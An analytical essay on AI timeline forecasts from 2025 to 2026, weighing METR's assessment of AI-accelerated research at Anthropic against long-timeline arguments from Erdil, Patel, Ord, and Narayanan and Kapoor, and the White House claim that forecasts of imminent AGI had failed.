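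Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a factor of 1.7 implies a far larger effect on researchers. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, and not the growth in training compute, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster. Cotra roughly estimated that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated 12 times.

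#### A result the model had nearly ruled out

In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. To produce a new forecast, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. The median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these futures was February 2027. The median was later when the futures also had to match a slower speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

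This procedure is reasonable if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But the model gave this result odds of less than one in 25, which is also a reason to think the model is wrong. If it is, its few surviving futures are a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this problem and listed possible faults in the model, but reached no firm conclusion about which was responsible. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors. Their simpler methods avoid the faulty model but rely heavily on the same company's data, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity.

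In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that company insiders had been publicly saying much the same as METR reported for some time, and that anyone who changed their mind greatly because of the report had previously made a mistake. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. By this standard, the dates that the AI Futures Project forecast earlier in 2026 were too late.

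#### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal and publish its overall conclusions, but readers can't see its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

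The public evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier Anthropic scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz pointed out that one can still argue from released models alone that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos in April 2026, and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out, but only Anthropic has them.

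In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. However, *The News International* reported that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

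The two companies may be at different stages. The forecast for 2027 requires only one company to automate its research, so slower progress at Google would not refute it. But Google's report shows that AI can write most of a leading company's code without noticeably speeding up its AI progress. The case for 2027 therefore depends on whether AI has begun to do more of the research itself. The best evidence on that is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic withheld.

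## Arguments made in 2025 that AGI or its effects are decades away

By 2025, people who expected AGI in 20 years were considered cautious forecasters with long timelines. Toner recalled in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that people used to disagree about whether such powerful AI might arrive within a couple of decades. Those who thought it might wanted to prepare, while the other side thought preparing would be a waste of time.

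Ord's *Broad Timelines* uses Ege Erdil's forecast as an example of a long timeline. Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. That forecast would have seemed alarmist by the standards of Karnofsky's 2016 estimate. Erdil said that most people would find his date aggressive, and that economists such as William Nordhaus thought AI might take another century.

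Two other arguments for longer timelines drew wide attention that year, one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the other from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The later of Erdil's two dates below comes from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

| Who | Event | Date given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | AI automates all remote work | 2045 (median) |
| Erdil | The US economy grows by more than 5% a year | 2055 to 2060 (median) |
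| Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | 2032 (50-50 bet) |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy | Over decades |

Only Erdil forecast that something like AGI would take decades. Patel's date was seven years away, though his argument implies a much longer wait if nobody solves the problem he identified. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast AI's effects and rejected AGI as a milestone.

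### Erdil's extrapolation from revenue

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, disputed a common argument for early dates, that AI has come so far in five years that little can be left to do. He asked which trend people were extending. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate, and labour's share of the American economy has moved so little that extending that trend gives a timeline of a century or more. He thought people were instead extending their sense of how impressive AI was, but nobody knows how impressive it has to be to do a whole job. He and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the start-up Mechanize, had made similar arguments on Patel's podcast earlier that month.

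Erdil preferred to extrapolate from the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to most of the industry. To calculate the revenue from full automation, he estimated that Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs they could do from home. He multiplied this by four to cover the whole world, then cut the result from about $30 trillion to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. Customers had spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's processors in 2024, so revenue would have to grow 200-fold. That is between seven and eight doublings, which would take seven or eight years at the recent pace.

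Erdil didn't expect the pace to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. NVIDIA's revenue had already been growing by a fixed amount each quarter since early 2023, rather than by a fixed percentage. In Erdil's central curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He said the exact figure wasn't essential, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away.

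That is not quite right, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate after each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (revenue grows by a fixed amount) | 127 |

A mild slowdown adds only three years. The dotcom bust is a good reason to expect some slowdown, but one example is a weak basis for choosing 30% over 10%, and that choice accounts for most of the decades in Erdil's forecast.

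Evidence from 2026 has so far weakened his premise. He put the whole AI industry's revenue in early 2025 at the low tens of billions of dollars a year. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were taking in $100 billion a year, which implies that revenue had been more than doubling annually. But the internet boom lasted ten years before it slowed, so 15 months of rapid growth is not enough to refute him.

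### Enough computation to replace everyone

Erdil reached a similar date by asking how much computing power AI workers would need. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, because evolution has had so long to make people good at them. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder tasks, so that by the time AI could do all remote work, it might need at least as much computation as the brains of the people it replaced.

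He assumed, as Cotra had in 2020, that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight billion brains do nearly 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could do 4 × 10²¹, as many as four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, the total in 20 years will be about 10²⁶, ten times what all human brains can do.

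Like biological anchors, this argument relies on an uncertain estimate of how much computing a brain does. Erdil also compared AI with every brain on Earth, although only some people do remote work. If remote workers make up a tenth of humanity, replacing them would take a tenth of the computation.

His evidence from the market is more persuasive. Dividing the industry's revenue by its stock of chips gave about $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading NVIDIA chip of the time. That figure was roughly equal to the world's economic output per person, and it had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved greatly. AI was therefore not earning far more from its computation than people earn from the computation their brains do. Whether this will hold when AI does harder jobs is untested.

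### Can AI research run ahead of the economy?

In most forecasts of AGI before 2030, including *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research first and then uses the extra speed to master everything else. Erdil doubted that research would come first. A researcher's job is full of messy details that coding tests leave out, so he expected it to be about as hard to automate as other remote work. He also thought that researchers need experiments and data as much as ideas, so even a data centre full of brilliant artificial researchers would soon be waiting for results. Many of the most important improvements work only at a large scale, so researchers can't discover them on small, cheap models.

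Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled. He expected explosive growth eventually, but only after AI had automated much of the economy and people had reinvested the proceeds in factories and chips.

Ord has made a similar argument, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary on the EA Forum. He thinks coding may not be the bottleneck in research, which also requires choosing experiments, noticing important conceptual problems and inventing new architectures. AI had not shown that it could do these things.

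The evidence from 2026 is mixed. METR's assessment of Anthropic, discussed in the previous section, suggests that AI was already speeding up research there, but at the end of 2025 workers in general were still using it for few of their tasks. Contrary to what Erdil expected, AI seems to have become useful to AI researchers well before it became useful to most workers.

Erdil's argument about experiments was better supported. Anthropic's progress sped up far less than its staff thought their own work had. That would make sense if researchers spend much of their time waiting for computing power, although the staff may also have overrated their productivity. Even Cotra's estimate of the gain in algorithmic progress is far below the tenfold acceleration that Erdil thought unlikely.

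### Patel's editor who never improves

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays for his podcast. These are short tasks that involve only text, so the models should have been good at them, but he rated their work five out of ten. A human editor might also start at five, but after six months would have noticed what the audience liked and what Patel always changed, whereas the models retained nothing between sessions.

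Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025) that people are valuable at work mainly because they learn from their mistakes and build up context. He wrote that language models can't do this, and he saw no obvious way to add the ability to the models of 2025. He therefore didn't expect them to transform the economy within a few years. He compared writing better instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first wrong note and giving the next one written advice. He argued that nobody would learn to play that way, however good the advice was.

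Patel disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who had told him that AI could automate white-collar work within five years even if the models stopped improving. He thought that, without further progress, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. He also rejected the usual explanation that big companies were slow to adopt AI because their managers were stodgy. In his experience, getting a model to work like an employee was hard.

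Patel nevertheless gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do his company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as well as people do. Thousands of copies could then learn different jobs and pool what they had learned, so such an AI might become superintelligent without better algorithms. He thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall after 2030, because the computation used to train the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year and could not keep growing that fast. Chips, electricity or money would run short. If AGI didn't arrive by the early 2030s, he thought the world might look fairly normal into the 2040s.

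#### Learning badly, but from far more examples

An author of *AI 2027* replied under Patel's essay that they disagreed about very little. Both expected AI to manage the taxes in 2028. The author also expected AI to learn on the job by the end of that year, because AI would by then be doing AI research, so inventions that might otherwise have come in 2032 would arrive within months. Most of the four-year gap therefore depends on Erdil's question of how far AI can speed up research.

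Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose own median was also around 2032, questioned the premise. He thought people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works in much the same way. Models do it worse because they misjudge their own work more often and learn less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree, and both were shrinking. He also argued that companies can make up for slow learning with much more training. He estimated that a person's brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon be using 10²⁷ to train a model, over 3,000 times as many. They can then run as many copies of the model as they like.

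Patel sharpened his argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), which describes companies that AI labs pay to build environments where models practice using a web browser or building an Excel spreadsheet. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills for themselves, and that if they weren't, AGI was not imminent. But a lab might sensibly pay for Excel training that earns money this year even if it expected a better method in three years. Patel estimated that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

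Mowshowitz drew a different lesson from his own work with AI. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he observed that once he had worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stayed solved, so users can accumulate methods even when the model doesn't.

Evidence from software so far supports Greenblatt and Mowshowitz, since AI now does much of the coding at leading companies and can handle far longer tasks than it could in 2025. Patel had partly allowed for this, because he thought written summaries could preserve more of what a model had learned in programming than in other work. His main claim, that AI cannot replace most employees until it learns as they do, is still untested.

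### Sceptics on the EA Forum

Some members of the Effective Altruism Forum were much more certain. One wrote in 2025 that there was "essentially no chance" of AGI within seven years, citing a finding that about three-quarters of AI experts didn't think scaling up language models would lead to AGI. Another post on the forum argued that a model that needs thousands of times as many examples as a person can't become an AGI, even if it learns continuously on the job. Its author called it impossible for AI to take over AI research within two years without a fundamental breakthrough or some other major jump in ability. James Fodor, a long-standing critic of the movement's AI forecasts, argued in a 2025 essay that high benchmark scores were poor evidence that models could handle unfamiliar problems.

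The point about benchmarks is fair, and people who expect AGI early often make it too. The experts' doubts are less decisive than they sound, because companies have not only scaled their models but also added reinforcement learning, software tools and longer reasoning. A forecast of AGI by 2030 can allow for more such changes. Greenblatt's reply to Patel also applies to the argument about examples, because a model that learns thousands of times less efficiently can still succeed if it has thousands of times as much practice.

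All these sceptics reasoned from what models could not yet do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, which appeared in the same newsletter as Erdil's case for long timelines, warns against that method. It cites a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Machine learning removed that requirement. The essay recommends reasoning from first principles instead, for example by estimating how much computation a task might need.

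The forecast that AGI won't arrive by 2030 can't be judged until then. The claim that AI research can't be fully automated in the near future has held up less well, because it is hard to reconcile with AI's contribution to research at Anthropic. Someone who thinks AGI requires a breakthrough also needs a reason to believe that nobody will make it soon, and the failings of present AI systems aren't such a reason.

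### Ord on the price of progress

Until about 2024, companies mostly improved language models by pre-training them on more text with more computation. They then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which taught models to reason at length before replying. In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this new source of progress was nearly used up.

Ord's main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed scores on a mathematics exam rising steadily with each tenfold increase in computation, but half as steeply for reinforcement learning as for longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore needed twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Ord combined this with two earlier estimates that making a model's training 100 times bigger improves the model about as much as giving it 1,000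 times more computation when it is used.

| Improvement | Pre-training | Longer reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on the exam | not estimated | 100 times more | 10,000 times more |
| One generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100 times more | 1,000 times more | 1,000,000 times more |

Companies could afford this at first because they were doing so little reinforcement learning. If it makes up 1% of the training bill, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point with its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord calculated that gaining another full generation this way would take five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that the industry may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

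Models can still improve by reasoning for longer, but the user pays for that every time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December, Ord used a METR chart to work out what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replaced. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40, but OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at the limit of its ability, half of which it failed. Ord suggested that METR's famous trend might, like Formula 1, show what was possible rather than what was practical. He called his evidence moderate and warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that might be several times too high.

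#### Cheaper every year

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful. But it argued that Ord had looked only at the newest models, and that the price of any given ability falls quickly once a model first achieves it. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath test. By December another model needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. That is roughly a fivefold fall per year, and Epoch estimated the usual rate at five to ten times. At a tenfold yearly fall, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch cautioned that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true fall may be slower.

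Epoch also doubted the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its charts and Ord was reading slopes from a few points. In a separate study, one method of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as steeply as another. If companies had doubled their slope since o1, they would need only 100 times more reinforcement learning, not 10,000, and Ord's gap would disappear. However, the study used far less computation than OpenAI does.

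Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objected to the way Ord measured cost. People also charge more for longer jobs, so AI's rising cost matters only if it rises faster than the cost of human labor. A reanalysis of METR's data, posted on LessWrong, found that successful runs near each model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. Ord had divided a budget big enough for the longest tasks by the length of a shorter one. The 3% figure somewhat understates AI's cost, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks, but even several times that would be far below human wages. The finding also counts against Erdil's expectation that AI would lose most of its cost advantage on harder work.

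Ord's two essays don't give a date for AGI, but they give reasons to expect slower progress. That slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. METR's time horizons were still growing fast, and the acceleration it found at Anthropic dates from October 2025, the month of Ord's first essay. He may still be right about reinforcement learning, because companies could have made these gains by other means. But his argument is now a much weaker reason to expect AGI later.

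### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case from outside the communities in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean that AI would remain a tool under human control and would change society at the pace of earlier inventions. The word did not mean minor, since they also counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

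Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people who expect sudden change fail to distinguish between several stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn these into products. People and organisations then decide to use the products, and slowly change how they work to get the most from them. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology* uses an AI code editor as an example of a product, and individuals making simple apps with it as an example of early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a breakthrough in methods would do little to speed up the later stages, so they expected the large economic effects to take decades. They described this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities.

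In *AGI is not a milestone*, published the following month, they pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to spread, and that even the Industrial Revolution produced average growth of under 3% a year. Firms have to redesign their work, train staff and wait for laws to catch up. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will also move to others, so the work AI has to master keeps changing.

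Electric motors could not redesign factories, which weakens the comparison with AI. AI that could do any office job might write the missing software, train the staff and reorganise the work. The closer it came to matching people, the less useful the history of motors would be as a guide. Narayanan and Kapoor were "extremely skeptical" that AI agents would slot into jobs like new employees. Their forecast is more fragile if Patel is right that adoption is slow because companies are waiting for models that can learn, and not for their own managers. Much of the delay could then end soon after such a model appears.

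#### A bomb everyone can see

Narayanan and Kapoor rejected AGI as a milestone by contrasting it with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb had exploded, nobody could doubt that it worked, and it changed the world immediately. They argued that people could doubt whether AGI had been achieved, and that it would not change the world immediately. The economist Tyler Cowen had called o3 AGI in April 2025, and nothing in particular followed.

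They thought every kind of definition of AGI failed. Some definitions describe it by its effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the AI can settle that. Other definitions require the machine to understand or reason as people do, which nobody can observe directly. The rest rely on benchmarks, which companies can learn to beat without making anything useful.

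This is a good objection to treating a company's announcement of AGI as an event that governments should act on. It is weaker against a forecast with a concrete test, such as Erdil's full automation of remote work or the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, because a gradual change can still have a date by which it is half complete.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that an improved version of o3 might soon satisfy some definitions of AGI, though people sometimes cite them as forecasting that AGI is far off. In *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a member of the EA Forum noted that Narayanan had described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, and asked how that could fall short of AGI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, confirms that their thesis does not depend on AI remaining weak. They expect it to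 hold even if AI begins to improve itself, because they think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but does not show that the essay is wrong.

AI had not had a large economic effect by autumn 2026, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But many people who expect AGI soon had predicted the same, so this is weak evidence against early timelines. A forecast that spans decades will take much longer to test.

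#### The 2026 restatement

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They now called advanced AI "transformative", expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, and said they took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that such automation would produce unlimited acceleration, but had admitted they could be wrong and asked for early warning systems. The new position is therefore more a change of emphasis than a retreat. All three still expected human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects.

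The restatement makes the wait look less inevitable. In one example, AI discovers drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by running part of the testing on computers. If such reforms succeed, AI's effects will arrive sooner than the history of electricity suggests.

They also reported a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because METR limited that finding to well-specified tasks. But AI would have to close most of the performance gap within about a year for the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast.

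## The claim in 2025 and 2026 that forecasts of imminent AGI had been proved wrong

Erdil and Patel argued that AGI would take longer than the earliest forecasts suggested. In August 2025 two White House officials went further and said those forecasts had already failed. OpenAI had just released GPT-5. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model had made him feel "useless relative to the AI". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* recounts that GPT-5 had record benchmark scores, but bugs spoiled the launch. OpenAI also cut off every older model without warning and quickly reversed the decision, and many people found GPT-5 worse for everyday use.

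On 9 August, two days after the release, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*). "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

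### The date, the takeoff and the single winner

Krishnan's claim was about the date, while Sacks wrote mostly about what happens once AI starts improving itself. He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would do this first, leave its rivals "in the dust" and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising in different things. He did not deny that AI was improving, and he warned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

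No well-known published forecast had a median as early as August 2025. The *AI 2027* team had given medians from 2028 to the early 2030s, and the Metaculus median at the start of the year was July 2031. Anthropic had one of the earliest dates, and at the end of August its co-founder Jack Clark still thought that powerful AI, as the company defined it, could be built by the end of 2026. GPT-5 could make such forecasts less likely to come true, but nobody could prove them wrong until their dates had passed.

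How much less likely depends on how surprising GPT-5 was. Take someone who gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and who thought a release as modest as GPT-5 was half as likely if AGI was on course to arrive by then as if it wasn't. The revised chance is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 11%

That is a large drop for one product launch. To bring the chance below 1%, which is closer to what people mean by proof, the release would have to be about 25 times less likely if early AGI was on course than if it was not.

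Sacks's argument about takeoff has a similar problem with timing. He wrote that companies shouldn't be able to overtake each other if one of them has achieved a rapid takeoff. This is correct, but the fact that they were still overtaking each other shows only that no takeoff had happened by August 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI does not take over the leading company's programming until March 2027, and rivals are only three to nine months behind, so close competition in 2025 fits the scenario.

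A close race before takeoff also doesn't guarantee a close race afterwards. Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI makes research ten times as fast. By the time its nearest rival reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If research only doubles in speed, that figure is six months, and the rival might still catch up. The outcome depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody could measure from the scores of released models in August 2025.

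Sacks had a stronger case against the prediction of a single winner. That prediction resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 idea of an AGI built in a basement, which Garfinkel had already criticised. By 2025 several rich companies had similar models, and Sacks also expected a big role for open-source ones, which he said offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. He counted five American companies at the frontier, though Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, found it unclear which five he meant.

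Sacks also thought that forecasts of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI, because people still had to prompt models and check their output. Lichtenberg cited a survey that found layoffs rose 140% in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs is weak evidence, and employers may like to blame technology. As of autumn 2026, Sacks's view of jobs had held up, since AI had not had a large effect on employment.

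His view of takeoff has not held up as well. In the assessment described two sections ago, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed from October 2025, two months after his post. That is still well short of one company leaving the others far behind, and Google DeepMind reported no comparable change.

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on his blog under the title *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme scenarios, whether destructive or utopian, and he found the replies to Sacks unconvincing. He was probably not endorsing Krishnan's view that AGI was still distant, because in April he had called OpenAI's o3 AGI. His position is closer to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AGI could arrive without changing much.

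### How close is imminent?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the fullest reply in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He compared the officials to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great war is growing, and declares the warning false in 1911 because there has been no war. He thought Krishnan's claim was reasonable if it meant that AGI wouldn't arrive within six months or a year, but he objected that people were using it to justify policies that made sense only if AGI was decades away.

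Mowshowitz argued that GPT-5 was a small improvement on o3 but a very large one on GPT-4, and that the trend should be judged by the comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI had made only one notable release between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but many between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users had become used to most of the improvement before GPT-5 appeared.

Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, supports Mowshowitz. According to 80,000 Hours, the best available models improved on it about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in the middle of the faster trend. It added that much of the acceleration probably came from letting models think for longer, which would be expensive to repeat. That is a reason to doubt that the trend would continue.

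Mowshowitz conceded several points, including that competition was closer than he would have expected, with three leading companies taking turns to have the best model. He also criticised a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40% of code, and 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A commenter objected that Amodei might have meant only Anthropic's own code. Amodei's forecast was still a better example of a failed forecast than anything Sacks or Krishnan had mentioned, because its deadline was about to pass.

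One LessWrong user accepted that progress was rapid but denied that it led to AGI. After trying the best models on mathematics and programming, the user was surer than ever that language models would not become general intelligences, but still gave a roughly 20% chance that they would transform the world, perhaps by killing everyone.

#### Marcus's eight to fifteen years

Mowshowitz was also answering the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had just published an essay in *The New York Times* titled "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking". Marcus wrote that the chance of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, and that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam". His critics replied that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model, since OpenAI had designed it to be cheap to run. Marcus answered that OpenAI had implied it was scaled up, and that if it wasn't, the company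 must have learned that bigger models were no longer worthwhile.

Marcus has a point, because a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars and chooses not to build a larger model probably expects a poor return from it. But that is evidence only about making models larger, and companies were already relying on other ways to improve AI, including having models reason for longer.

On Twitter, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Marcus about a range of four to 15 years for AGI. Marcus said he might agree to eight to 15, and that four seemed "awfully unlikely". Eight to 15 years meant 2033 to 2040, and Mowshowitz put the implied median at about 2036. Mowshowitz called the forecast highly reasonable but doubted that readers of the *Times* would have guessed that Marcus held it.

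He was probably right about the readers. Marcus disagreed sharply with people who expected AGI in two or three years, but his dates were close to those of many forecasters in the communities he criticised. He disagreed with Sacks and Krishnan more than the headline suggested, because he wanted governments to do much more about AI safety.

Sacks's own circle had no settled view on AI timelines. Jason Calacanis, who co-hosts a podcast with Sacks, predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. He later restated the prediction with a date of 2035. Mowshowitz pointed out that meeting the 2030 date would take something like superintelligence, and asked whether Sacks or Krishnan would call their colleague's forecast disproved too.

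### How far the forecasts moved

Forecasts did move later in the second half of 2025, so Krishnan was right at least about the direction. The journalist behind Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it for an article published in *MIT Technology Review* that December. Most said their timelines to dangerous AI had lengthened slightly over the year. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Their views about the danger had not changed. Kokotajlo called the officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

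Several interviewees said their critics had misunderstood the argument. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", which was consistent with his statement in 2016 that he expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Toner said that even if AGI were merely possible within the next 30 years, many people should be working on it.

But the belief that AGI is imminent has affected people's priorities. 80,000 Hours justified its 2025 change of strategy by arguing that AGI was plausible by 2030, and *AI 2027* owed much of its force to its dates. Someone who learned that AGI was 30 years away could still think it just as dangerous, yet reasonably spend this year's money differently. Russell's statement is therefore true of the claim that AGI would be dangerous, but less true of the claim that the danger should take priority over other problems now.

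According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast for what the site's users call strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, a delay of 28 months. Some delay was expected because a year had passed without AGI. In the invented distribution in the first section, a year without AGI moves the median about ten months later. Metaculus's users had a different distribution, but the comparison suggests that most of the shift came from users changing their minds.

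80,000 Hours says the change came partly because models' reasoning skills carried over to new tasks less than many people had expected. Companies had trained models to reason about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, but the skills mostly didn't extend to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event. A senior employee at one AI company said this had ruled out a route to very fast progress and lengthened his own timeline. Other reasons included the cost of longer reasoning and the failure of models to learn on the job, discussed in the previous section.

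The median Metaculus forecast for AGI slipped by two years and four months during 2025, which does not amount to a collapse. It was six and a half years away at the start of 2025 and just under eight at the start of 2026. Opinion shifted again early in 2026, when many experts began to predict that AI would soon be rapidly improving itself.

Most voters in the EA Forum's late-2025 poll didn't expect AGI soon, either. Only about 15% expected AI to do the intellectual work of human experts by 2030. The median answer was 2035, but the options jumped from 2032 to 2035, and *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* suggests the median would have been about 2034 if voters could have chosen any year. It also suggests that people who work on AI may have been more likely to vote, which would make the forum's timelines look shorter than they were.

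### Did the forecasts help the companies?

The argument shifted in early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. By Marcus's account, Amodei resisted letting the government use the company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, rejected these limits and signed a contract with OpenAI instead. On 2 March the writer Casey Mock published an essay that blamed the AI safety community for the government's appetite for AI. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reprints much of it.

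For years, rationalists and effective altruists had told politicians that AI was the most consequential technology in history and that whoever controlled it would control the future. Mock argued that once officials accepted this, they stopped thinking of AI as something to govern in the ordinary way, and an impulsive official was bound to want it. Mock compared Hegseth to a six-year-old who has watched endless advertisements for Happy Meals and is then driven past a McDonald's. Mock also wrote that the forecasts had been "nearly without exception, wrong", because the trajectory they described kept failing to appear.

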